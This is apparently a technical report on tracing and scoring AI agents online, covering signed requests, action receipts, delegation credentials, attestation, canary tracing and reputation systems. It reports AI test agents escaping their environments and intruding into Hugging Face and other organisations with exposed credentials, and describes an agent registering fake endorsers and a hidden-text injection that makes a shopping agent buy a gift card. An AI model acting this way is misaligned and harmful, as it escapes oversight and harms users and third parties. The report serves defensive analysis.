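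### When blocking unsigned agents would make sense

A site also has to consider what its mistakes cost. If letting in a malicious visit costs L and turning away a benign one costs C, blocking unsigned agents pays when

p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)(1 − a)C

If p is 1%, no attackers sign, and a malicious visit costs as much as losing a customer's visit, a site should wait until about 99% of benign traffic is signed before blocking unsigned traffic. If a malicious visit costs ten times as much, about 90% is enough. If it costs a hundred times as much, blocking is worthwhile even when no benign agents sign, but the site would then be refusing all agents.

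These thresholds assume that attackers do not react, but they probably would, because turning away unsigned agents would give them a reason to sign. If half of the malicious traffic were signed in the 95% row, the chance that an unsigned visit was malicious would fall from 17% to 9%, and half of the attacks would get past the block. The price of a domain would hardly deter groups that paid Fox Tempest's fees. Hijacked agents also raise m, because they sign with their operators' real keys.

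Blocking is also difficult because the website must first recognise the unsigned visitor as an agent. It can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign either. A rule against unsigned agents would therefore mainly affect those that identify themselves honestly but have not adopted signatures. An agent that passed as Chrome might still get in, so operators would learn to disguise their agents better.

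At today's level of adoption, blocking unsigned agents would mostly shut out real customers, including the telecom subscribers who had sent an agent to check their bills and anyone whose agent runs in their own browser, where signing is difficult. It would probably hurt small operators, such as the consumer organisation in Gillmor's example, more than OpenAI or Google.

A website could require extra checks only for riskier actions. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. Cequence recommends extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account, whatever name the visitor gives. A site could accept a known operator's signature as one way to pass such a check, and let unsigned agents ask their users to confirm instead.

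Requiring signatures outright is more practical where the defender knows which agents to expect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that governments require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to adopt verifiable agent identifiers. A water company could register the few agents its staff and suppliers use and make sure they all sign. An unsigned agent on its control network would then deserve an immediate response, because nearly all legitimate agents there would sign, and the company could phone the owner of any agent it blocked by mistake.

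## Tracing an action to a responsible party

A water company that registers every agent on its network knows whom to phone when it blocks one. Most organisations have no such register, so if an agent harms them, they must trace the action to a person or company. They need to link the action to the agent, the agent to its operator, and the operator or its user to someone who can answer questions, stop the agent or pay for the damage. Different people may be responsible for each of these. An operator can usually switch an agent off, but the user may be the only one who knows what the agent was asked to do, and a court may have to decide who pays.

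*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a harmed party needs this chain even where other safeguards work. Monitoring an anonymous agent, however closely, doesn't identify anyone to sue. A bad reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and preventive controls always miss something. The paper also concedes that the chain can end at the wrong person, because a stand-in may have registered the agent. Code signing has the same weakness, because people can obtain certificates through shell companies or borrowed identities.

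Signed programs and signed web requests supply only part of the chain:

| Link | What a signed program supplies | What a signed request supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | The publisher's name, if a log ties the action to the program | The agent's web address and the signed parts of the request | A trustworthy record of what happened next |
| Agent to operator | Nothing, since the publisher may not run this copy | A domain name, whose owner may be unknown | A verified identity for the operator |
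| Operator or user to someone who answers | Nothing | Nothing | Who gave the instruction, and what they allowed |

Researchers have proposed filling these gaps with action receipts, delegation credentials and hardware attestation.

### Action receipts

An action receipt is a signed record of one action by an agent, kept as evidence. Commercial monitoring tools already record what agents do, but they collect the records from the agent's own process or the operator's systems. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that a hijacked agent could omit or invent entries, and that an operator could edit them before the user saw them. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt:

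1. The agent shows the service an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that contains the user's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token's signature, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, and signs the encrypted version.
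5. It publishes the result in a public append-only log, where the user can find it by searching for a hash of the token.

For a receipt with contents b, the service publishes

r = Sign(service's private key, Encrypt(user's public key, b))

Even an attacker who controls the agent and all of the operator's systems cannot forge r without the service's private key. If the agent signed its own receipts, the attacker could use the agent's key to sign false ones. The attacker can't divert the receipts by substituting another encryption key either, because that would invalidate the token's signature. Most of the seven other receipt systems that Figuera compares have the agent's side do the signing, though in one of them, Signet, the tool server also signs its responses.

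Signed receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes, however large the action, because it holds hashes instead of the content. The user therefore needs a separate copy of an order to see exactly what the agent bought.

Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so the user can't tell whether it was idle or busy elsewhere. A dishonest service can issue a false receipt, although a real purchase involving a shop and a bank should produce one from each. A log could also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass the checks. The largest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera put at zero in May 2026, because services gain little by issuing receipts.

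Receipts mainly show users what their own agents did. A shop harmed by an agent already has its own logs, but wants to know who sent the agent. The shop could take the token to its issuer, but the receipt alone would not identify the sender.

Receipts also leave out the reason for an action. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a standard format for signed records of an agent's whole session. A record would include the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where it is available. It would hold the instruction that was missing from both of Dana's logs. But the record would usually come from the agent's side, and its signature shows only that nobody has changed it since signing. An investigator could compare it with receipts from outside services, and any mismatch would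 be a reason to suspect the agent or its operator.

### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential states what a user has allowed an agent to do, and until when. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build theirs on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their bookings from an airline. Their design uses three tokens:

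- **The user's ID token**, which an identity provider signs, as it does for an ordinary login.
- **The agent's ID token**, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- **The delegation token**, which the user signs. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out the agent's permissions and an expiry date.

In simplified form, if U is the user's token and A is the agent's, the delegation token is

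D = Sign(user's private key, (hash(U), hash(A), permissions, expiry))

A service that receives a delegation token checks it together with the user's and the agent's ID tokens, then checks whether the request falls within the permissions. The delegation token contains hashes of the other two, so a thief cannot attach it to a different agent. It can also include an address for checking whether the user has cancelled it.

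The agent's description can also prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that reads only text and logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The portal gives it a patient's records, including a video it cannot process, and the agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone. If the agent's token had included this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

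Writing the permissions is harder than signing them. Software can reliably enforce a rule about resources, such as which folders an agent may open, but not an open-ended description of a task. South and colleagues suggest letting users write instructions in ordinary language, having a model translate these into formal rules about resources, and asking the user to approve the result. The rules would hold even if someone later tricked the agent. But people stop reading approval requests when they see too many.

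The credential identifies a user, but only as reliably as the identity provider checks who its users are. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a robust digital identity. An attacker could open an email account in any name, so a shop might reasonably accept one for a small order but require stronger proof of identity for a large one.

Delegation has come closest to ordinary use in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's permission is a signed mandate tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction. The paper's own protocol also handles spending limits across several purchases. If an agent with an $80 total limit places two $60 orders at the same moment, each shop could check the limit and find its own order within it. The protocol prevents this overspending by reserving the money against the total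 before issuing a single-use credential.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can show a service which program the agent was running. The operator runs the program in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that keeps other software on the machine from interfering. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, trusted computers of this kind can issue a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input:

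output = program(input)

The certificate confirms which program ran, so an operator cannot claim to run a published version of an agent while running an altered one. It does not establish that the published version is safe, since a flawed program can also receive a valid certificate.

Attestation does not stop prompt injection, for a similar reason. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can prove that data came from a named website, but not that the data are true. An enclave could therefore confirm that an agent had read a genuine page from shop.example, even if the page contained planted instructions. The agent would follow them, and the attestation would still be valid because the right program had processed the real page. An attestation of the agent's program also does not cover a model that runs on another company's servers.

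Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes checking the action itself. The agent would have to attach a proof that the action obeys an agreed rule before anyone carried it out. Gabbay turns the rule into a sum that equals zero exactly when the rule holds. For example, if an order must charge the listed price p and go to the approved address a, and the agent's order charges c and goes to d (with addresses written as numbers), the test is

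(c − p)² + (d − a)² = 0

Neither square can be negative, so the total is zero only if both conditions hold. Standard cryptographic methods can then prove this to the shop without revealing the address. Such a proof would stop a hijacked agent from sending goods to a stranger, which attestation would not. But someone has to write the right rule, and Gabbay acknowledges that the proof does not establish that they did. Some instructions, such as "Buy the lamp Dana would like", have no obvious formula.

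### One purchase from order to dispute

Suppose Dana asks the shopping agent at agent.example to buy a desk lamp from shop.example. The agent may spend up to $80 there until Friday. If everyone involved had adopted these systems, the purchase would leave four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Who signs it | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation credential | Dana | This agent may spend up to $80 at shop.example until Friday |
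| Attestation | The processor's hardware | The operator's published program produced this order |
| Signed request | The operator | The order came from agent.example |
| Action receipt | The shop | The shop accepted this order at 2:05 pm |

If the shop has a question about the order, it can use the credential to find Dana's account or the web address to find the operator. If Dana doesn't recognise the order, the receipt shows when the shop accepted it.

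Now suppose a seller uses hidden text in a product description to tell shopping agents to buy a $75 gift card and email the code to a stranger. The agent obeys, and the shop accepts the order because it is under $80, comes from the right agent and arrives before Friday. All four pieces of evidence are genuine, and they link the order to Dana and the operator, although neither wanted the gift card.

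The receipt would at least let Dana discover the purchase quickly. The attestation would rule out an altered program, and the operator's session record might contain the planted text, which would implicate the seller. Dana could have prevented the loss with a narrower credential that allowed only purchases of lamps for delivery to one address. None of this settles who should pay. Flanagan says only that knowing who was involved, what authority they had and what they did would presumably help someone decide.

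### How victims traced agents that escaped from tests

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' systems without carrying any of this evidence. No public record clearly shows a victim tracing one of these agents to its operator without help.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that Hugging Face, in its disclosure of 16 July, could identify the intruder only as an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool. Hugging Face's account records would have pointed to the wrong people, because the agents had used credentials that its real users had left exposed online. The agents had also routed some of their activity through another company's cloud platform.

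OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account on a third company's service, where the agents had been storing material. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the intrusion.
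- Hugging Face then reported that the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, had turned up in its own investigation.

The match therefore depended on stolen credentials, a shared storage account and a server name. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had recognised the server name before the two companies spoke. The agents' main activity at Hugging Face had ended a week before that conversation.

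Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a configuration error had given Claude live internet access, although Claude had been told in its prompts that it had none. In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. SecurityBrief US reports that Anthropic had contacted two of the three affected organisations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the activity.

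In a third case, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers followed the same agents to text-sharing sites and to Vanderbilt University. The university's public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, along with the agents' search queries and one user's access key. The researchers could trace the agents because the agents wrote a great deal in places that anyone could read.

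Most victims still have to rely on the laboratory to tell them that its agents were involved. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A letter that month from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI had restricted outside auditors of the Hugging Face incident to one week of data. A laboratory may be the only party with the full logs, but it has reasons to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

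Better credentials would not have identified these agents, because an agent that has escaped its test environment is also outside any system that would sign its requests. Receipts might have helped a little. If Hugging Face had sent the rightful account holders receipts for any use of the exposed credentials, they might have noticed activity that was not theirs and raised the alarm sooner, though the receipts would not have led anyone to OpenAI.

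### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method for agents that don't identify themselves. They start from the way the evidence is split. A victim sees what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts, but it can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. A canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read, can connect the two:

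1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a canary where the agent will read it, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
3. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code appears in the model provider's logs.
4. The authorised body gives the provider the code and a narrow time window.
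5. The provider searches its logs, finds the session and identifies the account.

In Chocron and colleagues' tests, this method worked nearly perfectly when the operator did not try to evade it. A criminal could filter out odd codes or have another model reword everything the agent reads. For such cases, they use as the canary a combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject and layout of a web page. Removing those features makes the agent worse at its job. These canaries survived the rewording attacks that were tested.

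The method doesn't need the operator's cooperation, so it is more useful against attackers than a voluntary signature. But someone has to notice the agent while it is still active and work out which providers to ask, and those providers must keep logs and search them honestly. A search would still trace a stolen account to its rightful owner, and no provider has logs for an open model that attackers run themselves.

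If this system had existed in July, Hugging Face could have planted a canary during the intrusion and asked the main AI companies to look for it. OpenAI might then have learned that its agents were responsible before the intrusion ended.

### Proposals for agent IDs

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his co-authors proposed a general ID system in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), before most of these incidents. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID, and anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up information about it. The paper compares this to aviation, where an ID can refer to a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about the whole model. It argues that IDs are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it moves money or contacts real people.

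A later paper from the same centre, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), treats attribution as one of three jobs for shared systems outside the agent, along with shaping how agents interact and detecting and remedying harm. It argues that tying actions to a person or company would build trust and discourage misuse. This is plausible for companies with a reputation to protect, but less so for criminals who can buy someone else's identity.

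Standards bodies are still working out what an ID should refer to. NIST, the US standards institute, is working on agent identity. The IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. Flanagan reports that people at another session, on existing sign-in standards, discussed how engineers have often not clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent starts a second agent to do part of a job. A shop that receives an order from the second agent might need to know which software placed it, which running copy placed it, or only that someone authorised it.

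### Privacy and split identity

Flanagan worries that services could link one person's activities, and systems for tracing agents add to that worry. Services could do this even if no identifier names the person, by combining the information they exchange to establish trust. Delegation credentials make the problem worse. South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal so that a website can direct the agent to the right place, but the summary could also reveal the user's reasons.

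South and colleagues discuss one remedy, a credential that reveals only the facts a service needs. Sello lets only the user read a receipt's contents, but its public log still shows which service signed each receipt and which token it concerned.

China has built a national system that tries to keep agents traceable without revealing their users to businesses. He and colleagues describe it in a paper written before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the information between two government agencies:

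| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's verified identity and a pseudonym |
| State Information Center | The pseudonym and the agent linked to it |
| A business dealing with the agent | The agent's identifier |

Neither agency can connect a person to an agent by itself, so an investigator with legal authority has to obtain information from both. Each service receives a different pseudonym for the same person, so the State Information Center can't use its pseudonym to track that person on other services. A business that requires accountability can demand fresh signed proof with each call an agent makes, which ties the action to the agent.

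The design partly addresses Flanagan's objection. A shop could deal with Dana's agent without learning Dana's name, but it would see the same agent identifier on each visit and could build a profile of what the agent bought.

The system offers much less protection from the government. He and colleagues acknowledge that organisational rules rather than mathematics keep the two halves apart, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that having to approach two agencies at least leaves a record. The value of that record depends on whether anyone independent can inspect it and object. The paper reports no results from real use, and some of its authors work for the State Information Center and other organisations with a role in the system.

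Other designs place trust in different parties. In the European Union's digital wallet, users hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal. He et al. suggest choosing a design based on whether people have more to fear from private companies or the state.

### Limits that apply to every agent

An agent in a customer's own browser can look just like the customer. Loosemore's "Know Your Agent" briefing therefore advises services to treat a valid login session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person took the action.

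If an agent identifies itself, the service should check who runs it and what its user allowed. But for any action with serious consequences, the service should also apply its own safeguards, whoever or whatever seems to be asking. These include a spending cap, a confirmation request to the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. In the gift-card example, shop.example could have asked Dana to confirm before it emailed the code to a new address. That would have worked whether the order came from a signed agent, an agent posing as Chrome, or a thief with Dana's password.

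The confirmation has to reach the customer by a route the agent does not control. If Dana's agent can also read and answer Dana's email, a hijacked agent could approve its own purchase. Extra confirmations also make the agent less convenient to use.

Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a sign that signed permissions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together. He does not know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where a mistake may be much harder to reverse than a card payment.

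## Reputation scores for files and for agents

Spending caps and confirmation requests apply equally to well-behaved and troublesome agents. A service may also want to know how an agent has behaved before. Antivirus companies have worked on a similar question about programs for almost two decades. Their analysts cannot examine every new file, so the companies base each file's reputation score on circumstantial evidence.

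### The evidence behind a file's score

Lawrence (2024), in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep*, explains that Microsoft's cloud service tracks many billions of files. It can tell when it first saw a file, how many machines have it and whether anything suggests that it is malicious. Five kinds of evidence are common:

| Evidence | Why it helps | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: how many machines have the file | Good programs usually spread widely | A company's in-house software stays rare |
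| Age: when the vendor first saw the file | Malware rarely goes unnoticed for years | Every update creates a new file |
| Source: where the file came from | A company's own servers are usually safer than the open internet | An intruder may control those servers |
| Publisher: who signed the file | A publisher's past programs say something about its next one | Thieves sign malware with stolen keys |
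| Machines: where else the file appears | Malware tends to collect on badly kept machines | Careful users get infected too |

A program that a coding agent has just written scores badly on most measures of file reputation because it is new, unsigned and present on only one machine, much like malware made for a single victim.

### How Polonium passes trust between machines and files

In August 2010 the antivirus company Symantec began using an algorithm that judges a file by the machines it appears on. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. The researchers built a graph from three years of data that Symantec's customers had volunteered about the programs on their computers. Its nodes were 48 million machines and 903 million files, and each of its 37 billion links joined a machine to a file on it.

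Every node starts with an estimated chance of being good. For a file that analysts have already judged, the estimate is 0.99 if they judged it good and 0.01 if they judged it bad. For an unknown file, the estimate depends on how common the file is. A machine's estimate comes from a secret Symantec formula that reflects how people use the machine.

The nodes then exchange messages. If x is a node's status, good or bad, the message from node i to its neighbour j is

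m(i→j, xⱼ) = Σ φ(xᵢ) × ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × Π m(k→i, xᵢ)

The sum covers both possible statuses of i, and the product covers all of i's neighbours k except j. φ is i's starting estimate. ψ, which expresses how strongly good files are associated with good machines, is 0.5 + ε when the two nodes have the same status and 0.5 − ε when they differ. To score a file, the algorithm multiplies the file's starting estimate by all the messages it receives, then scales the results so that the chances of good and bad add to 1.

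Polonium changes one step of this standard method by feeding the files' scores into the secret formula, which recalculates each machine's reputation before the next round. Chau and colleagues made this change because sending messages directly from files to machines made the machines' scores swing too far, which in turn upset the files' scores.

Suppose a machine M holds two files, K and U. Analysts know that K is malware, and nobody has examined U. Because of K, the formula has lowered M's chance of being good to 0.2. If ε is 0.1, M's message to U is:

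- good: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44
- bad: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56

If U started at 0.5, its score falls to 0.44 just because it shares a machine with K. Symantec used a much smaller ε of 0.001, which would lower U's score only to 0.4994. It would then take about a hundred such machines to lower the score to 0.44. One infected computer therefore does little damage to a popular program's reputation.

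Chau and colleagues tested Polonium on files already known to be good or malicious, and set it to flag no more than 1% of the good ones. For files on at least four machines, it caught 84.9% of the malware after one round and 87.1% after seven. For files on two or three machines, it caught only 48%, which they considered too low to use. They suggest labelling a file "unknown" until about five machines have reported it. Around 850 million of the 903 million files (94%) had appeared on only one machine, so Polonium could provide almost no information about them.

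Polonium's false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for a tool that blocked files by itself, and Symantec relied on its other products to correct the errors. Symantec's own experts found that Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by ten percentage points in live use. A later method, Aesop, looks for files that often appear together on the same machines. *Guilt by Association* reports that Aesop caught 99.61% of malware while flagging 0.01% of good files.

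### SmartScreen and new publishers

Windows users encounter reputation scores mainly through SmartScreen, which checks programs downloaded from the internet. It looks up the file's hash and the certificate used to sign it. SmartScreen then runs known good programs without a prompt, blocks known bad ones, and shows a warning for unknown ones that the user can usually dismiss.

A new publisher's first program is normally unknown, even with a valid signature. Microsoft's guidance for developers says a program can need several weeks and hundreds of clean installations before the warning stops, though there is no exact threshold. The publisher's next release can then inherit the reputation of a trusted certificate, whereas an unsigned program has to build its reputation again with every update.

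From about 2013 to 2019, according to Lawrence, publishers could avoid the wait by buying an EV certificate, because SmartScreen gave a good reputation to any file signed with one. Haber (2012), in *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates*, warned that even these certificates would lose their reputation if they were used to sign malware. But a criminal with a fraudulent EV certificate could start with full trust, which may be why EV certificates cost several times more than ordinary ones on the black market. Microsoft no longer gives EV certificates any advantage.

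The current rules treat criminals and honest newcomers alike, and an established publisher may have to wait again when its certificate expires. Lawrence advises keeping the same company details on the new certificate and submitting a program signed with it to Microsoft before release. Apps from Microsoft's own store never trigger the warning. In *SmartScreen false positives*, the small developer abareplace (2026) complained that SmartScreen still warned users about an installer that had a valid signature and had passed VirusTotal's scans. The same app was available in Microsoft's store, and the developer reported several unsuccessful attempts to contact Microsoft.

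### What an agent's score would describe

A file's hash fixes its content, so evidence from one computer applies to every identical copy. Nothing fixes an agent's behaviour in this way, so whoever keeps the scores must decide what they are about. There are at least four candidates:

| Unit scored | What its history can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether a particular version often causes harm | Developers and intruders who use it share one score |
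| Operator | Whether a company prevents abuse and responds to complaints | One customer's abuse disappears in the average or counts against everyone |
| Instance, meaning one running copy | What this copy has done since it started | It starts with no history and may stop before it has one |
| User | Whether someone repeatedly misuses agents | Someone must track people, and a hijacked agent's victim gets the blame |

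The program is the closest equivalent to a file, but a reputation score for it would have been nearly useless against the intruders who used Claude Code and Codex, because millions of harmless sessions would have outweighed theirs. A score for a single instance is more precise but usually comes too late, although it could help a service decide when to cut off a session that is going wrong.

The operator is probably the best starting point for a website's reputation scores, because it lasts longer than any session, has customers to lose, and can close abusive accounts. Web Bot Auth signatures also identify agents at roughly the operator level. If the operator supplies a separate identifier for each customer, the website can keep a second score for each customer and act on that score first.

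*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, so it remains the same agent when its owner replaces the model. This suits a user who wants continuity. According to the paper, however, the model shapes what the agent does, so a record earned with the old model may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave with the new one. A scorer could reasonably give the old record less weight after such a change.

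An agent's reputation in one kind of work may not carry over to another. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes separate records for different contexts, such as writing code and auditing security. A shop might keep an agent's browsing record separate from its payment record, since years of harmless browsing are little evidence that its payments are honest.

### Turning a history into a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to score a history:

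score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The score estimates the chance that an agent's next action will be good. The formula adds one imaginary good action and one imaginary bad one to the agent's record, so an agent with no history scores 0.5. An agent with seven good actions and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8.

An agent with 9,998 good actions and no bad ones scores 9,999/10,000, or 0.9999. If someone then hijacks it and it takes 50 harmful actions, it still scores 9,999/10,050, or about 0.995. Its score would fall to 0.60 only after 6,665 harmful actions.

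Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old actions. Suppose the scorer multiplies the weight of every past action by 0.99 each time the agent acts. The weights of a long history then add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however many actions it contains. After 50 harmful actions, the good ones have a combined weight of 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5, and the harmful ones have the other 39.5. The score is 61.5/102, or about 0.60.

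| Point in the agent's history | Score without forgetting | Score with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| After a long good record | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| After 50 harmful actions | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| After 226 further good actions | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The faster score is much better at showing that something has changed, but it also discards trust that the agent has earned. An agent with 500 good actions scores almost the same as one with a million, and a short run of mistakes could ruin either score. Old offences fade just as fast, so a busy agent could return to 0.95 within minutes by making 226 harmless requests. The scorer could instead discount actions by their age, which an attacker could not speed up, or let bad actions fade more slowly than good ones. The second option would also punish an operator for longer after it had fixed the fault that let someone hijack its agent.

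Both versions rate the agent at about 0.99 or higher when it takes its first harmful action. They also assume that someone correctly labels each action. Antivirus analysts can re-examine a suspicious file because its content hasn't changed, but a website's operator usually has only a log of an agent's visit and may never discover that the agent copied a password.

### Discarding a bad name

People and companies also try to cheat reputation systems. They can abandon a name with a bad reputation, invent extra identities, submit false ratings, or behave well until a valuable target appears. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists all of these among the attacks an open system should expect.

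*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change names freely. In its model, players meet strangers at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. When names are permanent, everyone can keep cooperating because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. When players can change names freely and newcomers are trusted, someone can cheat for 2 points, change names and do the same in the next round.

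The players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Under this arrangement, established players cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they are established too. An established player who cheats another gains one extra point, but starting again under a new name means losing 1 point in the next round instead of gaining 1. Cheating therefore lowers the expected score of anyone with a better than even chance of staying for another round.

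This arrangement is unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. SmartScreen imposes dues on new programs by warning their users, and a website would impose them on unfamiliar agents by limiting their access.

Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. One is an entry fee for each name, which lets newcomers be trusted immediately but shuts out those who gain too little to justify paying. The fee would also have to exceed what an attacker hopes to steal. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person one pseudonym for each community and never replaces it, so the person stays anonymous but cannot escape a bad record there. China's planned system similarly uses a different pseudonym for each service.

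*Tempting the Agent* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that trade with one another, and argues that reputation alone may not be enough to discipline an agent's owner if nobody can identify or fine them. A new identity for an agent that signs its web requests costs little more than a new domain.

### Spending trust and inventing friends

An attacker may also build a good reputation to use it once. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

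A scorer can make this harder by weighting each action by its value, which Jøsang and Ismail's system allows. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 honest purchases worth $1 each and then commits a $5,000 fraud. It still scores 0.998 if every action counts equally, but only 0.17 if actions are weighted by their dollar value. The victim has lost the money either way, so a shop should also limit how much it risks on an agent whose good record consists of small purchases.

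Faking ratings is easiest for an attacker who can create many identities, a tactic called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent, on its own initiative, registers other agents to endorse it because this is quicker than earning a better reputation. The paper's main remedy is to tie every agent to a verified person or company, so that others can see when many endorsements come from the same source.

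A system can also give less weight to raters with little reputation of their own. Under Jøsang and Ismail's method, a rating from someone with no history has no weight. If a rater with eight good reports and no bad ones vouches for ten good actions by another agent, the system counts them as four. A patient attacker can get past this by having fake raters build up each other's reputations, as the eBay sellers did.

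A stronger defence limits the total trust that any group can receive from honest participants. *AgentValve* (2026) uses such a limit for payments between agents. Attackers can create any number of identities within their own group without increasing the trust it receives from honest agents.

### Ratings on a public blockchain

Agents already have a large open rating system, and its first months show how easily people can fill such a system with false ratings. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries where agents could list themselves and rate each other without a company in charge. The registries run on blockchains, shared databases that anyone can read and add to. They opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains a few days later.

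Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
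| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This method may also flag some honest people, such as customers of the same currency exchange. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

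The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around the rule by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have dealt with an agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Under De Rossi and colleagues' stricter original draft, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to rate it. That would have blocked ratings from strangers, though an agent could still have authorised its owner's other accounts.

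The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its basic score is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Some reviewers used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's designers warn against using the unfiltered average. They expected others to build better scores from the data with the help of reputation systems for reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that those systems did not yet exist.

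Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if they give a false rating. They would also require proof that a real interaction took place. If services began to issue signed receipts for their interactions with agents, those receipts could serve as proof.

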